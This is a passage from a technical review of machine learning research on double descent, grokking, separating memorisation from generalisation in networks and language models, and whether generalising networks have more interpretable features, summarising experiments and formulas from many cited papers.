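With one input, the model cannot fit both answers, so it learns a compromise close to the truth. With two inputs, it can fit both, but only by using the second input, which differs by just 0.1 between the examples. The second input therefore needs a weight of −1 to produce the recorded difference in answers, and the first weight has to rise to 2.1 to compensate. With a third input, which differs by 2, a small weight on that input is enough to produce the same difference, so the model no longer needs large weights.

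The σ column gives σ from the earlier linear regression formula, which measures how much the training inputs vary along a direction. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding inputs never raises the smallest σ until there are as many inputs as examples, and never lowers it after that, so the smallest σ is at its lowest at the interpolation threshold.

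For random inputs, there is an exact formula for the average damage. If the model has n examples and p unrelated, normally distributed inputs, and the noise in the answers has variance 1, the noise adds this much to the test error:

p / (n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and n / (p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1

With 100 examples, this gives:

| Inputs | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
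| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The same formula shows how extra data can do harm. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by fixing the number of inputs and varying the number of examples. In a model with 100 inputs, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 raises the error due to noise from 1 to 98.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that larger models are not always better. With 100 examples and 1,000 equally useful inputs, the minimum-norm model recovers only about a tenth of each correct weight, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of less noise.

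The model learns no features in this example, but the peak can have a similar cause in a neural network. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) traces it to the loss having almost no curvature in some direction at the threshold, so the data barely determine the weights in that direction. Suitable regularisation removes the peak in both kinds of model.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

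Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, make the most direct case for a single process. They treat training as a race between three patterns, meaning ways of classifying examples:

- a heuristic, which the network learns quickly and which generalises well
- an overfitting pattern, which it learns a little later and which generalises badly
- a slow pattern, which generalises well and which training eventually favours

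The probability that a pattern classifies a given training example correctly at time t follows an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

Here γ is the highest value the pattern can reach, α is its learning speed and b is the time at which it reaches half that value. Each pattern also has a score for how well it generalises. If several patterns classify an example correctly, the model averages their scores, unless training favours one pattern, in which case the model uses only that pattern's score.

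Davies and colleagues could switch between double descent and grokking curves by changing only the γ of the heuristic and of the slow pattern. If the heuristic is useful and the slow pattern is only moderately useful, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in double descent. If the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, accuracy stays low and then jumps, as in grokking.

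The model's account of grokking depends heavily on the network preferring the slow pattern. Suppose the overfitting pattern covers every training example and never generalises, while the slow pattern always generalises and so far covers half of the examples. Test accuracy is then 25% without the preference and 50% with it. Once the slow pattern covers every example, these rise to 50% and 100%, so without the preference the network would never finish grokking. The model assumes this preference, which theories such as circuit efficiency try to explain.

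Davies and colleagues found a heuristic of the right kind in modular division. Zero divided by anything is zero, and a network learns this early. The rule covers only about 1% of the table, but it lifts test accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the remaining test examples then drops below chance while the network memorises. This is probably because each answer occurs only once for any given nonzero dividend, so an answer the network saw with that dividend in training is wrong for every test example with the same dividend. Power and colleagues' run has the same small bump in accuracy, which is hard to see unless accuracy is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

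The framework's boldest claim is that increasing a model's size has much the same effect as training it for longer. If so, grokking should also occur as model size increases. Davies and colleagues tested this by training transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width grew, test loss fell, rose steeply at about the width where the networks could fit the training set, and fell again. Test accuracy caught up only at widths well beyond that point. They call this model-wise grokking.

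This prediction was new and came true, which counts in the theory's favour. But the experiment did not measure any patterns, so it does not show that wider networks learn the same things as networks trained for longer. Other theories can also explain a delay over model size.

### Competing circuits

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, reach a similar prediction from Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency. They examine how network size affects the critical dataset size, above which memorising requires larger weights than the general rule does.

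They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with 11 random starts for each setting. Wider networks needed less data to generalise. Networks of width 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. They measured how much a network could memorise by replacing all the answers in the addition table with random ones, and found that wider networks could memorise more.

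As a network gets wider, then, its capacity to memorise rises and its critical dataset size falls. Together these give four outcomes:

| Can the network memorise the whole training set? | Which circuit is more efficient? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not decisive | It memorises some examples, then may learn the rule to fit the rest |
| Yes | The memorising one | It only memorises |
| Yes | Neither, by much | It generalises partly |
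| Yes | The generalising one | It groks |

When the training set is small, a network passes through these outcomes from top to bottom as it gets wider. Its test accuracy rises, collapses and rises again, which is double descent. When the training set is large, the critical size is already below the amount of data by the time the network is wide enough to memorise all of it. The network then goes straight from the top row to the bottom row, and its test accuracy never drops.

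The experimental results were consistent with this. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy was zero at widths between 24 and 40. With 3,000, it only dipped, at widths between 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it didn't dip at all. This may also be why Song and Ye's small networks generalised without a delay.

Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, because the network would need more data before the rule became the efficient choice. They changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113 and kept 3,000 examples. Test accuracy then fell to zero at a width of 24, which had not happened with ordinary addition.

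In another experiment, they mixed the addition examples with subtraction examples that had random answers, which the network could only memorise. The network then had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised on addition. This figure is rough, because they tried only a few sizes and reported the best of three runs at each. They suggest that something similar may explain abilities that appear only in large language models.

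Huang and colleagues identified circuits only by their effect on test accuracy, so these experiments test the theory's predictions about performance, not what the networks contained. Their account also involves two causes of late generalisation. Networks in the bottom row generalise because the rule takes less weight, and their weight norm falls as they do so. In the top row, the weight norm rises, and networks generalise because they cannot reduce their training loss any other way.

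The position of the dip also differs from linear regression, where the error starts to fall as soon as the model passes the interpolation threshold. In Huang and colleagues' account, the worst region begins at the threshold, and accuracy recovers only once the network is wide enough for the general rule to become more efficient. The two curves have different causes, although they look alike when a plot covers only a few widths.

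### What happens to features when labels are wrong

If grokking and double descent both come from slow features overtaking fast ones, features should improve during the second descent. Researchers have looked for this improvement mostly in networks trained with some wrong labels.

*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) analyzes mathematically how a linear model learns over time. A "teacher" produces the correct answers from a list of hidden quantities. A "student" receives the same quantities, but some are much weaker than others. Gradient descent learns a direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so it learns a quantity that is ten times stronger in a hundredth of the time.

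The student's test error depends on only two numbers:

error = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures how large they are. At the start both are zero and the error is 0.5. Suppose R and Q both rise to 0.5, which lowers the error to 0.25. If Q then rises to 1 while R stays the same, the error returns to 0.5. If R later rises to 0.9, the error falls to 0.1.

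Roughly speaking, the student learns the strong features first and then overfits them. Until it learns the faint features, the part of each answer that depends on them acts like noise, and the weights on the strong features adjust to fit it. Double descent can therefore occur even if every training label is correct. The error falls again once the student uses the faint features to fit that part of the answer, but not if they are too faint to learn in the available time.

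To compare the linear model with a real network, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise and different amounts of weight decay. In both models, strong weight decay prevented overfitting, a moderate amount made test error fall and rise once, and a small amount gave double descent. However, only the shapes of the curves match, because they did not identify fast or slow features inside the ResNet. Also, "learning a feature" in the linear model means putting weight on an input that was there from the start.

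Experiments that change the learning speeds provide stronger evidence. Davies and colleagues cite two studies of this kind. Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent over training time by giving different layers different learning rates. Stephenson and Lee avoided it by removing the slowly learned features or making the network learn them faster.

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, examined the representation directly, although they varied the network's width, not its training time. They wanted to know what a network does with mislabelled images once it is large enough to fit them all. For each one, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer and checked whether most of these belonged to the mislabelled image's true class.

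If they do, the network still represents a mislabelled cat among the cats and treats its label as an isolated exception. New images of cats would then be safe from the error. The results depended on the network:

| Network and data | Share of mislabelled images placed with their true class |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | About 70% near the threshold, then nearly 100% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Falls near the threshold, then returns to about 60% |
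| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Falls to zero at the threshold and stays there |

The ResNet result contradicts the hypothesis, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The network's test error fell a second time even though its representations grouped mislabelled images with the class they were wrongly assigned. Isolating mislabelled images may help some networks, but the second descent does not require it.

Smoothness is another possible explanation for double descent. According to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), when networks are just large enough to fit the training data, their outputs change abruptly around training examples, especially mislabelled ones. Wider networks fit the same examples smoothly. This is closer to the explanation for linear regression, in which extra inputs let the model fit the same answers with smaller weights.

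Chou and colleagues followed a network through double descent over training time, using the same measures they had applied to grokking. While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose, which means that the encoder was separating the classes less well. A linear probe also classified more images correctly than the network did, so the readout was using the encoder's output poorly. While accuracy was recovering, the activations came to match the noisy training labels better than the correct ones. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the double descent and these signs disappeared.

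They describe this as two stages: the representation deteriorates, and then the readout learns mostly from wrong labels. These stages do not explain the recovery very well, because learning wrong labels would not by itself make a network better at classifying new images. Label noise also cannot be essential in general, because Henighan and colleagues' toy models had none.

During grokking on the arithmetic tasks, the encoder improved throughout the plateau, whereas during double descent it got worse before test accuracy recovered. This is evidence against a shared process, at least for these networks. But the encoder also got worse in the disputed case of grokking on MNIST, so that case is more like double descent than like grokking in arithmetic.

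*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) concludes that researchers still have no agreed explanation for double descent with noisy labels.

### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson offers a broader explanation of double descent that does not depend on learning speeds or circuits. A model that can represent almost anything can still generalise if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias. One example is a polynomial of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It uses higher-order terms only when the data require them, and it did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, whatever the amount of data.

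To measure simplicity, Wilson uses the effective dimensionality of the loss:

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and α is a constant. A direction adds almost 1 to N if its λᵢ is much larger than α, and almost 0 if it is flat. For example, N is about 2 when α is 0.1 and the curvatures are 10, 1 and 0.01. In both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, effective dimensionality rose until the models could fit the training data and then fell along with the test error. Wilson explains this by arguing that flat solutions take up more of the space of possible weights in larger models, so training is more likely to find one.

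Wilson's account explains why large models can end up with good solutions, but not how long training takes to reach them, and it is not meant to explain grokking. A network that groks may well be biased towards simple solutions, but it still spends most of its training at a solution that generalises badly.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, do apply one measure to both phenomena. It comes from *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) and starts by writing a model's prediction as a weighted sum of the n training answers:

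f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

The number of effective parameters is n times the average of s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² over a set of inputs, where sᵢ is the weight a prediction gives to the i-th of the n training answers. A model has one effective parameter if every prediction is the average of all n answers, since each weight is then 1/n, and n effective parameters if every prediction copies a single training answer.

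The measure can give very different results for training inputs and new ones. For the three linear models in the earlier example, it gives:

| Inputs used | Effective parameters on training inputs | Effective parameters on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 842 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

At the threshold, the model's predictions for new examples combine the two training answers with large positive and negative weights. For a new example with inputs 1 and −1, the prediction is 21 times the first answer minus 20 times the second, so the recording error of 0.1 becomes an error of 2.1. With a third input, the model still fits both training answers exactly, but its predictions for new examples are much simpler.

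Jeffares and colleagues treat each training step as a small linear change and add up all the steps, because a neural network's prediction is not a weighted sum of training answers. This approximation is accurate when the steps are small. They trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. As width increased past the interpolation threshold, the number of effective parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images.

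They then repeated two earlier cases of grokking: Kumar and colleagues' regression task, in which the weight norm rises, and Liu and colleagues' MNIST task, in which it falls. In both, the gap between the two counts of effective parameters grew as test error fell. The measure therefore captures something common to double descent and grokking that the weight norm does not.

Jeffares and colleagues measured a result that different processes could produce. A model that generalises after fitting its training data exactly has to behave more simply on new inputs, whether it generalises by learning features or by shrinking irrelevant weights. They also did not test modular arithmetic, where the evidence that features change is strongest.

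A second descent does not guarantee good generalisation. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators trained on n images, each with m noisy versions. Test loss starts to rise when the model has around n parameters and peaks at around nm. It then falls, but levels off above its earlier minimum.

In ordinary regression, both variance (how much a model's predictions depend on which training set it was given) and bias (the error that remains after averaging its predictions over training sets) fall beyond the peak. In the diffusion models, variance falls but bias grows, because larger models come closer to reproducing their training images. The same happens in a simplified model with a fixed first layer. In these models the second descent leads towards memorisation, whereas grokking by definition leads away from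 it.

### What a single account would have to predict

A single explanation of grokking and double descent is more useful than two separate ones only if it predicts how a change that affects one phenomenon will affect the other. "Bad solutions first, good solutions later" is too general to do this, because it describes almost any curve that ends in good performance.

The explanation based on learning speeds passes this test best. Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent partly by slowing the later layers, which learn faster. Davies and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that grokking networks generalised sooner when their embeddings had a higher learning rate than the later layers. In both cases, bringing the speeds closer together helped. Explanations based on noise at the interpolation threshold give no reason to expect this in grokking.

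Weight decay is a harder test, because it keeps the student from learning the slow features in Pezeshki and colleagues' model but makes networks generalise sooner in modular arithmetic. Davies and colleagues speculate that it speeds up generalisation by hindering memorisation. How much weight the generalising features need might explain both effects. Faint inputs need large weights to have any influence, while Fourier features need less weight than memorising a large table does. If so, weight decay should hinder generalisation in an arithmetic task where the general rule takes more weight than memorising the examples.

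Power and colleagues doubted that grokking was double descent partly because grokking occurred far from the interpolation threshold. But in simple models, delayed generalisation can also occur close to the threshold. Vedantam and colleagues describe work by Beck and colleagues (2025) on logistic regression, a linear classifier, which found that generalisation is delayed when the training data are close to the point where a flat boundary can only just separate the classes.

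The claim that model size and training time are interchangeable is the easiest to check. Researchers could train networks of increasing width on modular addition for the same number of steps and measure the Fourier features in each. If Davies and colleagues are right, these features should develop in the same order as width increases as they do when one large network is trained.

Linear regression suggests that the claim has limits. In a linear model whose inputs are all equally strong, test error peaks as model size increases. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the second descent over training time to features of very different strengths, which such a model lacks. The two forms of double descent can therefore have different causes, and a theory that connects grokking to one may not extend to the other.

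## Can the parts that memorise be told apart from the parts that generalise?

In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can remove most of what a network has memorised and keep the rule it has learned. In language models the separation is less precise, and removing memorised text also damages some useful abilities.

Whether memorised examples can be removed without damaging general rules depends on where a network stores each. If memorised examples have their own neurons, deleting those neurons could remove private or copyrighted text and leave everything else intact. If memorised examples and general rules share neurons but use different directions, researchers have to edit the weights more finely. If they use the same directions, any edit that removes one will damage the other.

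### Fitting false answers and learning the rule

When a network gets a training example right, we can't tell whether it memorised the answer or worked it out, because both give the same result. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, therefore trained networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a two-layer network with 500 squaring neurons fitted almost the whole training set, false answers included, and still got almost every unseen pair right.

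This is possible because each answer's score is a sum over neurons. For an unseen pair, the neurons that implement the rule together give the correct answer the highest score, and it stays highest as long as the memorising neurons contribute less than its lead over the other answers.

To find the two kinds of neuron, Doshi and colleagues calculated each neuron's inverse participation ratio, averaged over its input and output weights. The neurons fell into two groups, one close to single waves (a high ratio) and one with many frequencies (a low ratio). The team then deleted neurons one at a time, in both orders:

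| Neurons deleted first | Accuracy on false training answers | Accuracy on correct training answers | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Highest ratio | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

The bottom row shows that the network relied on the rule even for training examples it could have memorised.

With enough weight decay, the network gave the true answers to the corrupted examples, so training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy reached 100%. Neurons with a high ratio replaced almost all those with a low one. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activation, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output. In transformers and three-layer networks, only weight decay stopped the memorising completely.

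### Is the split between neurons clean?

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found that the neurons that memorise are only partly separate from those that generalise. Liu and Lu trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong, and compared two ways of extracting the rule.

One way to separate the parts that generalise from those that memorise is to keep some whole neurons and remove the rest. Liu and Lu ranked neurons either by inverse participation ratio or by "strength", the largest contribution a neuron could make to any answer. They then kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on held-out examples. This helped when few answers were wrong, but much less when many were.

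The other method, frequency filtering, keeps part of every neuron. It finds the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, keeps that frequency in the input and output weights, and deletes the rest. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network got nearly every unseen pair right. A second network, built from the deleted frequencies, still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but did poorly on unseen pairs.

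The filter seems to reveal the rule rather than create it. It turns every neuron into a pure wave but does not change the phases, which in the trained networks were already close to the pattern that the Fourier algorithm needs.

In wide networks, the neurons that Liu and Lu selected for the rule did not overlap with the smallest set that could reproduce the false answers. But filtering only the selected neurons worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the other neurons must also have carried part of the rule. Doshi and colleagues had described the two groups as distinct and independent subnetworks. That description fits their squaring network with 35% false answers better than it fits ReLU networks with more noise, where the rule and the exceptions separate more cleanly by frequency than by neuron.

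### A sparse network inside a dense one

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found in *A Tale of Two Circuits* that a split between neurons develops during grokking. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity, where only three of the 40 inputs matter. At each stage of training, they removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest input weights, until removing more would have changed an answer.

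Before test accuracy jumped, the network needed a large share of its neurons. Afterwards, it needed six in three of the runs and eight in the other two. In the runs with eight, each neuron might detect one of the eight possible combinations of three two-valued inputs. Merrill and colleagues constructed a solution with six neurons. They suspect the networks use something similar, but did not confirm this from the weights.

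Tracing the surviving neurons back through training showed that their weights were about the same size as the others' until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while the rest shrank. From then on, these few neurons alone reproduced the full network's answers on the test set, while the remaining neurons did so less and less well. A random group of the same size served as a comparison.

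Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one, but caution that the dense one is "not exactly memorizing". Their evidence comes from a transformer trained on modular addition. Before the transformer grokked, its test accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, as in He and colleagues' two-layer network. It had therefore learned part of the rule while it still seemed to be only memorising.

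### When can one model hold a rule and its exceptions?

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when a model can both memorise and generalise. Each training input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of w⋆ · x, where w⋆ is a fixed direction that defines the rule. With probability ε, the label is set by a coin flip, and Farné and colleagues call these random labels facts. A successful model must recall the facts and apply the rule to new inputs.

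A linear model cannot do both well. Even if it knew w⋆ exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong. Kernel machines can do better, and a simple kernel shows why:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ is the similarity between two inputs, scaled so that an input's similarity to itself is about 1. With 10,000 dimensions, the similarity between two different inputs typically has a magnitude of around 0.01. The squared term is then about 0.0001 for two different inputs, but about 1 for an input compared with itself. The model can therefore use the squared term to store one label with almost no effect on its other answers, while the linear term encodes the rule.

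The balance between the terms matters. For a model trained with squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the amount of regularisation λ that gives the best accuracy on new inputs:

λ = μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², or zero if this is negative

A larger μ⋆² reduces the regularisation the model needs, because the squared term absorbs the exceptions and the linear term does not have to fit them. When λ reaches zero, the model recalls every fact and also has the lowest error on new inputs that this type of model can achieve. This happens when μ⋆²/μ₁² is 0.94 if 10% of the labels are facts, and 5.3 if half of them are. If the ratio is smaller, the model has to forget some facts to apply the rule as well as possible, and if it is larger, the model recalls all the facts but applies the rule less well.

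When there is a lot of data, the kernel machine that both memorises examples and learns the rule makes more errors on new inputs than the best possible learner of the rule. With a hundred times more examples, its error falls to a tenth of what it was, while the best possible learner's would fall to a hundredth.

These models have fixed features, so Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their features. The networks learned to tell cats from dogs and to recall random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. The team then froze each network's features and retrained only the readout. The readout that was best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong when it used random features, but got all of them right when it used the features of a four-layer network. This task may be easier than the one in the mathematical model, because all the exceptions are cars and the network can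 recognise them as a separate group.

### Memorised answers that depend on the rule

Memorising can also make use of the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on two-step questions about invented people, with 5% of the training answers wrong. At first the networks gave the true answers to the corrupted examples, and only later learned the false ones. (Liu and Lu's networks fitted the false answers slightly sooner than the correct ones, which they link to training on the whole dataset at every step.)

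The addition network still computed the true answer after it had memorised the false one. Du and colleagues applied the readout to the activations of earlier layers to see which first digit it would give. At layer 2, it gave the true digit in about 50% of the corrupted examples and the false digit in about 10%. At layer 3, it gave the true digit in about 0% and the false digit in about 100%.

To answer a two-step question such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a network must first identify the mentor, unless it has memorised the final answer. Du and colleagues tested whether this difference holds by erasing the mentor's identity from the network's activations. The network became worse at questions that required reasoning and also, to a lesser extent, at recalling memorised false answers.

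In the addition network, the researchers found neurons involved in both memorising and generalising. One responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network had memorised the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the neuron's activation for that input fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. Deleting such neurons would therefore remove part of the rule for addition as well as the memorised exception. When the researchers instead restored the activations of the higher layers to their values from before memorisation, the network lost most of the false answers and got every unseen sum right.

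### Removing memorised text from a language model

Nobody knows the full set of rules in a language model, so researchers can't search its weights for a known pattern such as a wave. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

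The loss on a memorised example usually has high curvature, because small changes to the weights can destroy the memory. But each memorised example is sensitive to different directions in weight space. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1, which is lower than that of a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example. Averaged over a large dataset, the directions used for memorising should therefore look flat, and those used for general skills should look curved.

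Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They split the weight matrices in three of its 32 layers into components and ranked the components by curvature. They kept the top ones, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On memorised historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove, did nearly as well on the training passages (6%), but the model still completed 60% of the quotations.

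The edit also affected other abilities:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model repeated every step of the original solution and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy on rare facts more than on common ones. Accuracy fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities. The edit may harm arithmetic because the model has memorised many sums, or because exact calculation uses precise mechanisms that few other tasks need. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few inputs depend on a direction, and some of those inputs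 may need it to apply a genuine rule.

A simpler edit also casts doubt on how much curvature matters. Deleting the smallest components of the weight matrices, without measuring curvature, left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations memorised, and it harmed the prediction of ordinary text slightly less than the curvature-based edit did. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model and in an image classifier trained with 10% false labels. In the classifier, the curvature-based edit reduced the share of false labels that the network reproduced from 82% to 3.5%, and the network then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images.

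Researchers also disagree about where models store memorised text. Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers were the most involved in Pythia, another family of open models. The team removed memorised text by changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work by Menta and colleagues in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation. These findings can all be correct, because an edit can interrupt a recitation at any layer the recitation passes through, even if the model stores the text in a different layer.

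### Keeping memorised text separate from the start

Memorised text may be harder to remove from a network than memorised false labels. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained language models on short stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons most responsible for memorisation worked much better on the random strings than on the natural stories. Removing the natural stories did more damage to the model's general ability, probably because the model reproduced them partly through what it had learned about language. False labels are more like the random strings, so experiments with them may make separation look easier than it is for most text.

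Sending all updates from repeated stories to a reserved set of neurons did not solve the problem. The models learned more slowly, and deleting the reserved neurons still harmed the models because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

Ghosal and colleagues had more success with neurons they call memorization sinks. All text trains a shared group of neurons, but each passage also switches on its own fixed selection from a reserve pool. Other passages rarely train the same combination of neurons, so details of the passage build up there. After training, they delete the whole pool. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones, without making the models worse at predicting new text.

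### Prior knowledge and causal tests

The methods differ in what researchers must have before they start:

| Method | What researchers need in advance |
|---|---|
| Pruning by inverse participation ratio (Doshi and colleagues) | Knowledge that the rule uses waves |
| Frequency filtering (Liu and Lu) | Knowledge that the rule uses waves |
| Selection by neuron strength (Liu and Lu) | Correct answers to held-out examples |
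| Smallest active subnetwork (Merrill and colleagues) | A network that has already generalised |
| Restoring earlier activations (Du and colleagues) | A copy of the network from before it memorised |
| Balanced Subnet | A list of passages to remove |
| Curvature edit (Merullo and colleagues) | Ordinary text, and some memorised passages to help choose the layers |
| Memorization sinks (Ghosal and colleagues) | A label for each passage before training |

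Frequency filtering separates memorisation from generalisation most cleanly, but only because researchers already know the form of the rule. The curvature edit doesn't require this knowledge, but it removes some arithmetic ability and factual recall along with the memorised text.

A score such as the inverse participation ratio or the average curvature only describes the weights. A separation is causal if changing one part affects only memorising and changing the other affects only generalising. The two pruning orders used by Doshi and colleagues meet this standard. Merrill and colleagues showed that a few neurons are enough to compute the rule, but they had no false labels, so they could not test whether the other neurons memorise. The curvature edit shows that recitation depends on the flat directions, but arithmetic depends on them too.

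Even a successful edit may only block access to what a model has stored. Merullo and colleagues expect that memorised text could return after further training. If it returned after training on unrelated text, the information must still have been in the weights.

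## Are features easier to interpret in networks that generalise, and can the readings be trusted?

The most detailed explanations of learned features come from networks that generalise well. This may be because a feature that works on new data is more likely to match a concept people already have. But researchers have explained the same weights in conflicting ways, even when the network generalises perfectly.

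### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. They reasoned that people can only interpret fairly general features, and that a network trained on data with little variety can do well by memorising instead of learning such features.

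They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates its levels at random, but only the layout varies. Most of the features they could interpret were in the third of five convolutional layers and detected the objects that the game rearranges, such as coins, enemies and saws. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised the game's few colour patterns, and later layers responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

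To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, scored eight features from each network. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and had a sensible effect on the network's prediction of success. Averaged over networks and researchers, the results were:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
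|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels. As the number of training levels increased from 1,000 to 30,000, generalisation and interpretability rose together. Below 1,000, adding levels improved generalisation but not interpretability. The interpretability scores were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged 9%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the scorers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. They still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

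Another of their experiments did not go as the hypothesis would suggest. They tried to interpret neurons by generating images that activate them strongly. This method works well on photograph classifiers, but for CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour. Adding visual variety to the game, with randomly generated characters and noise, did not help. They suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

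Grokking offers some support for a link between interpretability and generalisation. Stander and colleagues trained a network to multiply permutations and tracked how closely each neuron's activations followed the cosets of some subgroup. The typical neuron's activations had no clear pattern at first, but rapidly became almost constant within each coset as validation loss became small. This shows that interpretable structure can appear as a network generalises, without any change in the training data.

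Hilton and colleagues also asked whether very large networks might gain interpretable features through double descent, even without varied data. Their experiment could not answer this because it changed the number of levels, not the network size.

### What counts as interpretable?

The scoring rules favoured features that generalise. A feature lost marks if it responded to background objects, which have no bearing on success in a new level. But in a network trained on 100 levels, the predicted chance of success rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network could have used background objects to identify the level and the character's position. Someone who knew the 100 levels might have been able to interpret features that responded to those objects.

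When Henighan and colleagues trained toy networks on few examples, the weights looked messy plotted by feature, but plotting the training examples instead showed neat polygons. Whether a network seems interpretable therefore depends on whether the observer tries concepts that match it, and a failure to interpret it may mean only that the observer tried the wrong ones.

The length of an explanation is a less subjective standard. A rule for modular addition takes a few lines however large the table is, but an explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated examples grows with each one. By this standard, networks that generalise are easier to explain, even if both kinds are equally tidy in the right basis.

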